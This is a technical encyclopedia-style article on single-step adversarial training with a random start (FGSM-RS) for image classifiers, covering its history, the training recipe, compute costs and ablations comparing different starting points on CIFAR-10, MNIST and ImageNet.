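# Single-step adversarial training with a random start (FGSM-RS)

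## Adversarial training and why one-step attacks were abandoned

Single-step adversarial training with a random start (FGSM-RS) trains image classifiers to classify pictures correctly even when someone has altered them slightly to fool the classifier. Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced it in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) and reported that it matched the robustness of the standard adversarial training method with a fraction of the computation. It uses a single-step attack that researchers had tried in training since 2014 but had largely given up on.

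### Adversarial examples and the training objective

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks that classify photographs accurately will mislabel the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Random noise does far less damage, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

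A study of adversarial attacks must specify how much the attacker may change an image, and the usual rule limits the change to each pixel value. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers. The attacker may change all of these numbers at once, but none by more than a radius ε. Papers usually write ε in 255ths because image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows each value to shift by up to eight levels. The set of all permitted changes δ is called the perturbation ball because it contains every change of size at most ε under the L-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest entry, although its shape is a cube. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the ball to approximate the changes a person would not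 notice, and leave better measures of visual similarity to later research.

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss ℓ on the training images small, the loss being a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each image x with the worst loss anywhere in the ball around it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

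If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to it can fool the network. The loss of a deep network is a bumpy function of its input, so finding this maximum inside the ball is generally intractable. In practice, the trainer runs an attack to find a δ that makes the loss fairly high, holds that δ fixed, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights at x + δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when δ is the true maximiser and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the adversarial loss falls during training.

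The loss an attack finds never exceeds the inner maximum, so the training loss can fall either because the network has become robust or because the attack has become worse at finding the perturbations that would hurt it. Most of the history of one-step training concerns the difficulty of telling these two cases apart.

### One step and many steps

The cheapest attack in use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the loss were a linear function of the input, with gradient g. Then

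$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each term involves one pixel value only, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Under the cap |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the best choice is to move that value by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. That sum has one term per pixel value, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect on the output. For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging change in the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images made with a radius of a quarter of the full pixel range.

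For a deep network, the formula is an approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is guaranteed to find the best perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. Where the loss curves, the gradient at the clean image can be a poor guide to the loss near the edge of the ball.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with curvature by taking smaller steps and measuring the slope again after each one:

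$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and clipping moves any pixel value that has gone past the limit back to it. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from a random point in the ball. To train on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they used seven steps of size 2/255, the setting later papers call PGD-7.

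The attack steps have to run one after another, and each needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as the pass that updates the weights. Training with N attack steps therefore needs N + 1 passes per weight update, while ordinary training needs one. PGD-7 training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and FGSM training about twice as much.

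### How researchers measure robustness

Papers in this field report two figures for a trained network. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. This figure is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because an attack can fail to find a harmful change that exists. Weak attacks miss more of these changes, so they overstate robustness more.

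Wong and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 50 PGD steps of size 2/255 from each of 10 random starting points (PGD-50-10). An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after all ten runs. This attack is much stronger than any they used in training, but PGD is known to miss some adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two weaknesses of PGD. The first is its fixed step size. The loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a large number of steps is little evidence that an attack is strong. The second is the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, and PGD cannot tell which way to change the input, even if adversarial examples exist nearby. On one published CIFAR-10 model,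 dividing the output scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, let PGD find many adversarial examples that it had missed.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of 2ε and halve it whenever progress stalls; one uses cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, two months after the paper by Wong and colleagues, and has since become the usual test for comparing defences.

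### One-step training from 2014 to 2019

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM as a training tool from the start. They minimised an equal mixture of the losses on clean and FGSM images, recomputing the FGSM images as the weights changed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random noise of the same size. Uniform noise between −ε and ε left the error at 90.4%, so noise by itself gave no protection. They measured robustness with the attack they had trained on, so the improvement could have come about in either of the two ways.

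On larger data, one-step adversarial training gave little protection against iterative attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, using a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. At ε = 8/255, training raised accuracy under this attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, almost the accuracy on clean images. Under an iterative version of the same attack, accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no defence. They also found that networks trained on FGSM images could classify FGSM images better than clean ones. They attributed this to label leaking, in which a one-step attack computed from the true label changes images so predictably that the network learns to infer the label from the change.

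Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave a more general account in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They argued that a sufficiently flexible network can minimize the FGSM training loss in two ways. It can have no high-loss points in the ball around each training image. Or its loss surface can bend so sharply near each image that the gradient there doesn't lead to the high-loss points. FGSM then returns a harmless change, so the training loss is low even though damaging changes remain in the ball. This second case is a form of gradient masking.

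They found signs that the ImageNet network trained by Kurakin and colleagues had learned to weaken one-step attacks rather than resist them. The cosine similarity between its one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an undefended network of the same design. Its gradients were larger than the undefended network's, so the loss around the images was not simply flat. One-step adversarial images made from the defended network were also weaker against other, undefended networks, which is hard to explain if the defended network had only learned to resist such images.

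If the misleading curvature sits close to the image, a small random jump before the gradient computation should escape it. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea, R+FGSM, which in its usual form spends half the radius on the jump and half on the step:

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\big)$$

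The random jump moves each pixel value up or down by ε/2. Adding it to the least-likely-class attack raised the error rate of the defended ImageNet network from 26.6% to 64.8%. It was much less effective as a training method. A small MNIST network trained on R+FGSM images classified more than 90% of such images correctly, but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. This result came from one network on an easy dataset, so it was rather weak evidence for ruling out random starts in general. The paper's proposed defense was to train on adversarial images generated from other, fixed networks. This helped against attacks made without access to the defended network, but not against iterative attacks aimed directly at it.

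Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD, although it needs more computation than FGSM. They had some reason to trust it, because PGD runs from 100,000 random points around the same image ended at distinct peaks with very similar losses, which suggests that a higher peak would be hard to reach by following gradients. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under 20 PGD steps at ε = 8/255. Networks that they trained on FGSM at large radii showed no robustness to PGD, which they attributed to label leaking. They considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train on at small radii, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same perturbation.

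These papers mostly describe FGSM-trained networks at the end of training. Wong and colleagues looked at what happens during training, and found that the robustness is often real for a while and then disappears within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). They called this catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to near zero, while the network still resists the one-step attack used in training. Unlike ordinary overfitting, which shows up as a gap between training and test accuracy, catastrophic overfitting makes PGD accuracy collapse on the training images as well. In a run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with FGSM starting from the clean image, the collapse came around epoch 23. PGD accuracy on the test set fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss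 under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been almost as strong as the multi-step one. *SORA* (2026), a recent paper on fast adversarial training, still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

None of this was known in 2019, and efforts to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training focused on PGD. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used the fact that one backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the image. PGD training uses only one of the two at a time. After each pass, the "free" method updates the weights and also moves the perturbation by a full step of ε, then clips it to the ball. One pass would give each image only a single adversarial step, so the method repeats each minibatch (the small group of images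 behind one weight update) m times in a row. It also divides the number of epochs by m, so that the total number of passes stays the same as in ordinary training. The perturbation carries over from one minibatch to the next, even though the images are different.

With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, this gave 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack with 10 restarts. The PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues got 45.53% on the same test but took about seven times as long to train. Raising m from 2 to 8 increased robust accuracy by about 13 points but lowered clean accuracy by more than 5. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the method for its adversarially trained models.

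Shafahi and colleagues also stated what most of the field then believed, that training on FGSM, with or without a random start, gives robustness to one-step attacks but none to PGD. On this view, a defence was only as good as the attack used to train it, and real robustness required several gradient steps per image, whether the trainer ran them all for each weight update or accumulated them by replaying minibatches.

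## The 2020 recipe, step by step

"Free" training uses only FGSM steps in its attack, yet its networks resist PGD. This counted against the view that FGSM could not produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues looked for a difference between "free" training and plain FGSM training, and they settled on the attack's starting point.

Plain FGSM starts from the clean image, while "free" training starts from the perturbation left over from the previous step. There is little reason to expect that perturbation to suit the new images when the minibatch changes, so Wong and colleagues guessed that the main benefit came from starting from a nonzero perturbation.

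The argument has a gap because, with eight replays per minibatch, only the first step starts from another minibatch's perturbation. The other seven continue from a perturbation of the same images, much as in PGD, except that the weights change a little between steps. The robustness of "free" training could therefore come entirely from these repeated steps rather than from its starting point. To find out, Wong and colleagues trained with single FGSM steps and no replays, once starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation and once from a random point. Both versions produced networks that resisted PGD, and the random start did slightly better, so they made it the basis of the method.

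### One training update

For each minibatch, FGSM-RS goes through five steps:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ₀, with a separate random number between −ε and ε for every pixel value of every image.
2. Run the network on x + δ₀ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Clip the result so that no value differs from the original image by more than ε.
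5. Run the network on the attacked image x + δ, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

In symbols, with λ as the learning rate,

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathcal{U}(-\epsilon,\epsilon)^d$$

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_0 + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_0),y)\big)\Big)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

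Each image gets a new random start every time it appears in training. The network trains only on attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight.

For CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues adopted ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255 after trying a range of step sizes. If the loss at the random starting point rises with each of two pixel values in an image, the step adds 10/255 to both. Measured in 255ths from the original image, suppose the first value starts at +3 and the second at −6. The step takes the first to +13, which is outside the ball, so clipping brings it back to +8. It takes the second to +4, which is inside the ball, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The network then trains on the image with these two values 8 and 4 levels higher than in the original.

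When the gradient points upward, every start above −2 ends at the limit of +8. The starts are uniform over a range 16 levels wide, so 10/16 of the pixel values (62.5%) end at the limit and the rest are spread evenly between +2 and +8. More generally, for a step size α between ε and 2ε, a fraction α/(2ε) of the values end at the limit, and every value ends at least α − ε from the original. At α = 2ε, all the values end at the limit, and the random start affects the final perturbation only by changing where the trainer computes the gradient.

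The older one-step methods fit the same pattern with other choices of start and step. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write most one-step attacks as a single formula,

$$\delta = \psi\Big(\eta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big),$$

where η is the starting perturbation and ψ either clips to the ball or does nothing. At ε = 8, a pixel value with an upward gradient ends up as follows:

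| Method | Start | Step | Clipping | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM | 0 | 8 | Not needed | +8 |
| R+FGSM | −4 or +4 | 4 | Not needed | 0 or +8 |
| FGSM-RS | Anywhere from −8 to +8 | 10 | Yes | Anywhere from +2 to +8 |

Wong and colleagues suspected that a network trained only on pixel changes of 0 or ±ε learns to resist those changes but few in between. They concluded that training examples need to span the whole ε-ball. FGSM-RS only partly achieves this, because with α = 1.25ε every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by at least ε/4.

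Clipping cancels part of the gradient step. The pixel value that started at +3 moved up only 5 levels instead of 10. The average movement over all possible starts is about 6.9 levels. De Jorge and colleagues measured this reduction on whole images and found that clipping makes the perturbations more like random noise. They describe this as a trade-off, since a wider random start leaves less room inside the ball for the attack.

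Clipping to the ball does not keep pixel values within their valid range. If the attack adds 8 to a pixel value of 252, the result is 260, above the maximum of 255. A second clip, to the valid range, would cut the change from +8 to +3. Wong and colleagues do not include this clip in their printed algorithm or mention it in *Fast adversarial training using FGSM* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2019), the README file of their released code. The algorithm in *SORA* has a separate line for it, just before the weight update. Anyone who rebuilds FGSM-RS from Wong and colleagues' printed algorithm has to decide whether to add the clip, which matters only for pixel values within ε of either end of the range.

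### Gradient passes per update

Each FGSM-RS update takes two forward-backward passes through the network. The first computes the gradient at the random start to create the attack, and the second computes the gradient at the attacked image to update the weights. PGD-7 takes eight passes per update, and "free" training takes one, like standard training.

The number of epochs matters as much as the number of passes per update. The table below multiplies the two for the main CIFAR-10 runs of Wong and colleagues. For "free" training, the epoch count includes every replay, so 96 epochs means 12 visits to each image with eight passes per visit.

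| Training method | Passes per weight update | Epochs | Passes per training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" (m = 8) | 1 | 96 | 96 |
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 40 | 320 |

"Free" training therefore needs half as many passes per update as FGSM-RS but 1.6 times as many in total. De Jorge and colleagues make the same comparison. The times per epoch that Wong and colleagues measured are roughly in the ratios shown in the second column, so the pass count is a fair guide to computation.

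In their abstract, Wong and colleagues describe FGSM-RS as needing no more compute than standard training in practice. This is only loosely true. They acknowledge that an epoch of FGSM-RS takes as much compute as two standard epochs, and a standard run with the same number of epochs and the same speed techniques would need half the passes. They compare the training time of FGSM-RS with the time people usually spend training a standard network quickly to a reasonable accuracy.

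FGSM-RS also doesn't use the input gradient at the attacked image. The backward pass that updates the weights could supply it with almost no extra computation, since backpropagation would only have to continue through one more layer. "Free" training uses this gradient for its next attack step. *SORA* compares it with the gradient from the random start and treats a growing difference between their directions as an early sign of catastrophic overfitting.

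### The cyclic learning rate

Wong and colleagues took their other time savings from DAWNBench, a competition to train standard, non-robust networks to a set accuracy as quickly and cheaply as possible. The leading entries used many specialised tricks. Wong and colleagues chose a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic, which work for almost any network and take only a few lines of code.

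The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. A high rate makes fast progress, but early in training it can send the weights so far off course that the loss blows up, and late in training it keeps them jumping around a good solution when they should be settling into it. The cyclic schedule puts the high rates in the middle. For a run of T epochs with peak rate λ_max, the rate after t epochs is

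$$\lambda(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\cdot 2t/T & \text{if } t\le T/2\\ \lambda_{\max}\cdot 2(T-t)/T & \text{if } t> T/2\end{cases}$$

In a 30-epoch run with a peak learning rate of 0.2, the rate rises to 0.04 after 3 epochs and 0.2 after 15, then falls back to 0.04 after 27. Mądry and colleagues trained for about 200 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.1 and lowering it at epochs 100 and 150. According to Wong and colleagues, the cyclic schedule lets standard CIFAR-10 networks reach benchmark accuracy in tens of epochs instead of hundreds.

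Wong and colleagues set the peak learning rate separately for each training method, raising it as far as possible without making the training loss diverge. This gave 0.2 for both FGSM-RS and PGD-7 but only 0.04 for "free" training. They do not explain the difference. It is probably because "free" training updates the weights eight times in a row on the same 128 images, so the updates go in similar directions and add up to a much larger change. The low peak may also help to explain why "free" training gained less from the cyclic schedule than the other two methods.

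It is less clear which part of the schedule helps. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested the rising part alone. They trained an 18-layer network with PGD for 110 epochs, and in some runs raised the learning rate gradually from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5% without this warm-up and between 48.1% and 48.4% with it. A gradual start therefore seems not to improve accuracy in a long run at a moderate learning rate. It may still be necessary in a 15-epoch run, where the peak rate is twice as high and the network has little time to recover from a bad start, but this experiment did not test that.

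Besides saving time, the short schedule helps avoid catastrophic failure. In the README, Wong and colleagues list long training and fine-tuning at very small learning rates among the ways FGSM training can fail catastrophically.

### Mixed precision

Neural network software normally stores each number in 32 bits. Mixed-precision training does much of the arithmetic in 16 bits, which takes less memory. It is also faster on newer graphics processors, which have circuits called tensor cores that multiply 16-bit matrices especially fast. On processors without tensor cores, it still saves memory but loses most of the gain in speed.

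But 16-bit numbers cover a narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero. The standard remedy is loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and divides the weight gradients by the same constant afterwards. Rounding could affect the attack in FGSM-RS as well as the weight update. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry's size matters only if it rounds to zero. It then has no sign, and that pixel value stays at its random start.

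Wong and colleagues used NVIDIA's Apex software library at two settings. For ImageNet they chose O1, the more conservative setting, which uses 16 bits only for operations that work well at that precision. For CIFAR-10 they chose O2, which converts nearly the whole network to 16 bits, and they left out loss scaling because they had no trouble with vanishing gradients there. They found this combination slightly faster. Mixed precision is optional, and the released code also runs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

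Both techniques also speed up PGD training, so the difference in training time between a fast FGSM-RS run and an older PGD run without them is only partly due to the one-step attack.

### Additions for ImageNet

ImageNet has far more images than CIFAR-10, and they are much larger. Wong and colleagues used two more techniques from the leading DAWNBench entries to train on it.

The first is to begin with small images and enlarge them as training goes on. The 15 epochs fall into three phases: 6 epochs on images resized to 160 pixels, 6 on images resized to 352 pixels, and 3 on the entire image. The computation in a convolutional network grows roughly with the number of pixels, so the early epochs are faster, and an epoch in the last phase took almost five times as long as one in the first. Small images also take up less memory, which leaves room for larger minibatches. The network can carry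 what it has learned from one phase to the next because it slides the same small filters across an image of any size. It learns coarse shapes in the fast early epochs and detail in the slower later ones. The learning rate is lower by a further factor of 10 in the second and third phases.

The second technique changes where weight decay is applied. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update to discourage overfitting. Wong and colleagues stopped applying it to the batch normalisation layers, which bring each feature in the network to a standard mean and spread, then multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. They give no reason for the change. The usual argument is that a network has few of these scales and shifts, so they contribute little to overfitting, while pulling the scales towards zero weakens the signals that pass through the network.

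The ImageNet code for FGSM-RS is mostly adapted from the code for "free" training. This makes the ImageNet comparison somewhat cleaner, since the two programs have fewer incidental differences. The training schedules still differ a great deal, with 15 epochs for FGSM-RS and 92 for "free" training.

### Settings

The CIFAR-10 network is a PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. "PreAct" means normalisation and the non-linear function come before each convolution instead of after it. The ImageNet network is ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network.

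| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | PreAct ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Radius ε | 8/255 | 2/255 or 4/255 |
| Step size α = 1.25ε | 10/255 | 2.5/255 or 5/255 |
| Epochs | 15 or 30 | 15 (6 + 6 + 3) |
| Minibatch size | 128 | Larger for small images, smaller for large ones |
| Learning rate | One cycle, peak 0.2 | Cyclic, lower in the second and third phases |
| Arithmetic | Apex O2, no loss scaling | Apex O1 |
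| Graphics processors | One GeForce RTX 2080 Ti | Four GeForce RTX 2080 Ti |

The headline time of 6 minutes on CIFAR-10 comes from the 15-epoch schedule. Wong and colleagues used the 30-epoch schedule to compare different starting points. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch is 391 weight updates and the 15-epoch run has fewer than 6,000.

The CIFAR-10 runs use stochastic gradient descent with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and momentum of 0.9, so each update follows a running total of past gradients in which older ones count for less. Pang and colleagues list the same learning rate, epochs, minibatch size and weight decay for FGSM-RS in a table of 21 adversarial training methods. The settings vary widely across these methods. Weight decay ranges from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and Mądry and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay can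 lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. Their experiments used PGD training, so the effect on FGSM-RS could be larger or smaller, but a gap of a few points between FGSM-RS and an older published result could easily come from settings like this one.

The printed algorithm also doesn't specify whether batch normalisation should run in training or evaluation mode during the attack. In training mode, the layers compute each feature's mean and spread from the current minibatch, whereas in evaluation mode they use running averages from earlier minibatches, as the finished network does. The choice affects the gradient that the attack follows. Pang and colleagues compared the two modes in PGD training on CIFAR-10. For an 18-layer ResNet, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 83.5% and barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack (48.5% to 48.8%). For five other networks, it raised clean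 accuracy by about one to two points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than half a point.

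## Controlled comparisons of the starting point

A difference in weight decay or schedule can change robust accuracy by several points, so testing the random start requires runs that differ only in where the attack begins. Wong and colleagues ran one such experiment on CIFAR-10 and another on MNIST, where they also varied the step size.

### Three starts on CIFAR-10

All the CIFAR-10 runs used the same network, the same 30-epoch schedule and a step size equal to the full radius, α = ε = 8/255, as in plain FGSM. Each result is the average of three runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines chance factors such as the initial weights and the order of the images. The test attack was PGD-50-10.

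| Start | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniform random | 85.32% | 44.01% |

The clean accuracies are within a percentage point of each other, so a test on clean images would not show that the zero-start networks have no resistance to PGD. Their 0.00% accuracy under PGD was measured at the end of training, after catastrophic overfitting, and an earlier checkpoint would score higher.

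The random start beat the carried-over perturbation by 1.6 points. Wong and colleagues give no standard deviations for these runs, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion later measured a standard deviation of 0.56 points for FGSM-RS over five seeds. With that much spread, a gap of 1.6 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Wong and colleagues put little weight on the gap and concluded that the important thing is to use a non-zero start, whichever one the trainer chooses.

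The result for the carried-over perturbation fits poorly with the suspicion in "Fast is better than free" that training examples need to span the whole ball. If the perturbation begins at zero, as in the printed algorithm for "free" training, the first step changes each pixel value by +ε or −ε. Each later step leaves the change at −ε, 0 or +ε, because clipping undoes any move past the limit. The network therefore trains almost entirely on these three values, the paper's suspected cause of the zero start's failure, yet it reached 42.37% robust accuracy.

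Other kinds of randomness also work. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes hiding a random subset of the image's pixels instead of adding noise. This stabilises training, whereas hiding no pixels is the same as zero-start FGSM, which collapses. Another variant in the same paper reached 45.2% under PGD-50-10. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had already found that randomly dropping input pixels reduced the failure of one-step training for some of their MNIST networks, though dropout in the middle layers did not help. They did not use input dropout in their ImageNet experiments because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy on that dataset.

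Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the main comparison with five seeds and a slightly higher peak learning rate. The zero-start runs ended at 0.02% and the FGSM-RS runs at 45.10%. The step size also differed, at 8/255 for the zero start and the recommended 10/255 for FGSM-RS, so this replicates the comparison of whole recipes more than the effect of the start alone.

They also varied the start in two-step PGD training. With both steps at ε/2, robust accuracy was 48.43% from the clean image and 45.06% from a random point. Doubling the step size raised the random-start figure to 48.07%. A random start can therefore lower robustness when the steps are too short to make up for it. Step size also matters for the zero start. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that zero-start FGSM with a step of 4/255 does not collapse. The 0.00% in the table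 above is for a zero start with a full step.

### The ablation against R+FGSM

The R+FGSM method of Tramèr and colleagues already had a random start, yet their MNIST network classified only 18.0% of images correctly under a PGD attack. Wong and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes the parts of a method one at a time, to find out why.

FGSM-RS can start anywhere in the perturbation ball. At ε = 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, R+FGSM instead starts each value exactly 0.15 above or below the original, so every start is a corner of a cube half as wide as the ball.

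In their appendix, Wong and colleagues write the R+FGSM start as normally distributed noise multiplied by ε/2, without the sign function that fixes the size of the jump. Under that formula, about a third of the pixel values would start further than ε/2 from the original. The omission is probably a slip, because they describe the start as being on the surface of a hypercube, which agrees with the original method. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* lists the version without the sign function under its own name, FGSM-NR.

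The methods also differ in step size, which is ε/2 for R+FGSM and ε for the version of FGSM-RS in this experiment. Wong and colleagues trained all four combinations on MNIST with ten seeds each. The third column below shows where a pixel value ends up if its gradient is positive and the trainer clips the result to the ball.

| Start | Step | Final change | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
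|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or +0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 0 or +0.30 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| −0.15 or +0.15 | 0.30 | +0.15 or +0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform, −0.30 to +0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 to +0.30 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform, −0.30 to +0.30 | 0.30 | 0 to +0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The accuracy of the original R+FGSM varies widely between runs. Because accuracy cannot fall below zero, a mean of 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 means that at least one of the ten runs ended above 65% and at least one below 20%. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues got from a single network is well within this spread, and another seed might have given them a much higher accuracy.

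The full step alone made no clear difference. The drop from 34.58% to 26.53% is about half the standard error of the difference (roughly 15 points). The uniform start alone raised the mean by 38 points. Adding the full step to the uniform start raised it by another 13 points and nearly removed the variation between seeds.

The two full-step versions change pixel values by the same average amount, 0.225, although one averages 26.53% and the other 86.21%. On MNIST, at least, the average size of the perturbation does not explain the benefit of the uniform start. The ablation does not identify which property of that start does, because switching from the corners of a half-width cube to the uniform distribution both extends the starts further out and fills in the space between them. Separating the two effects would require a run with uniform starts between −0.15 and +0.15, or one with starts at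 the corners of the full ball.

### Few seeds and one network

Three seeds are enough to show a difference as large as 0% against 44%, but they are much less useful for estimating how often a method fails. None of the three random-start runs on CIFAR-10 can have collapsed, because the other two would then have needed to average 66% to give the reported mean, far more than this network reaches. But a setting that collapses in one run out of five has about an even chance of completing three runs without a collapse. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the recommended setting still collapses occasionally.

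Running more seeds also does not test whether a result holds for other networks or datasets. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that FGSM-RS is sensitive to the network's architecture and works only with particular step sizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the starts on two more datasets. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the random start usually delayed the collapse to larger radii. At ε = 8/255, however, both starts ended at essentially 0%, while ten-step PGD training reached 52.08%.

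On ImageNet the zero start did slightly better. Its robust accuracy was 42.1% at ε = 2/255, compared with 41.1% for FGSM-RS, and 30.6% compared with 27.8% at ε = 4/255. Its clean accuracy was also higher at both radii. Neither method collapsed. These are single runs, so the differences of one to three points may be noise. Wong and colleagues also tested FGSM-RS on ImageNet at these two radii, but they compared it with "free" training, not with a zero start. Their results are good evidence that one-step training works at this scale, but not that it needs a random start.

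### Does FGSM-RS equal PGD training?

Wong and colleagues also made the stronger claim that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD-based training. Their best CIFAR-10 setting, with α = 10/255, reached 46.06% robust accuracy. They compared this with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD-7 in 2017.

The older figure comes from a different network and a weaker test attack, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Mądry and colleagues used a residual network with layers ten times the usual width and tested it with 20 PGD steps and no restarts. Both differences should favour the older result, because Mądry's group had found that networks with more capacity become more robust under PGD training, and a weaker attack overstates robustness. The same network scored 50.0% under seven steps, so the choice of attack can matter a good deal. FGSM-RS therefore did match the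 published benchmark, with a smaller network and under a harder test.

However, the training schedule favoured FGSM-RS. When Wong and colleagues retrained PGD-7 on their own network for 40 epochs with the cyclic learning rate and mixed precision, it reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD-50-10. In this comparison, the closest like-for-like one in their paper, PGD-7 leads FGSM-RS by 4.6 points. FGSM-RS had higher clean accuracy (83.81% compared with 82.46%), which offsets a small part of the gap.

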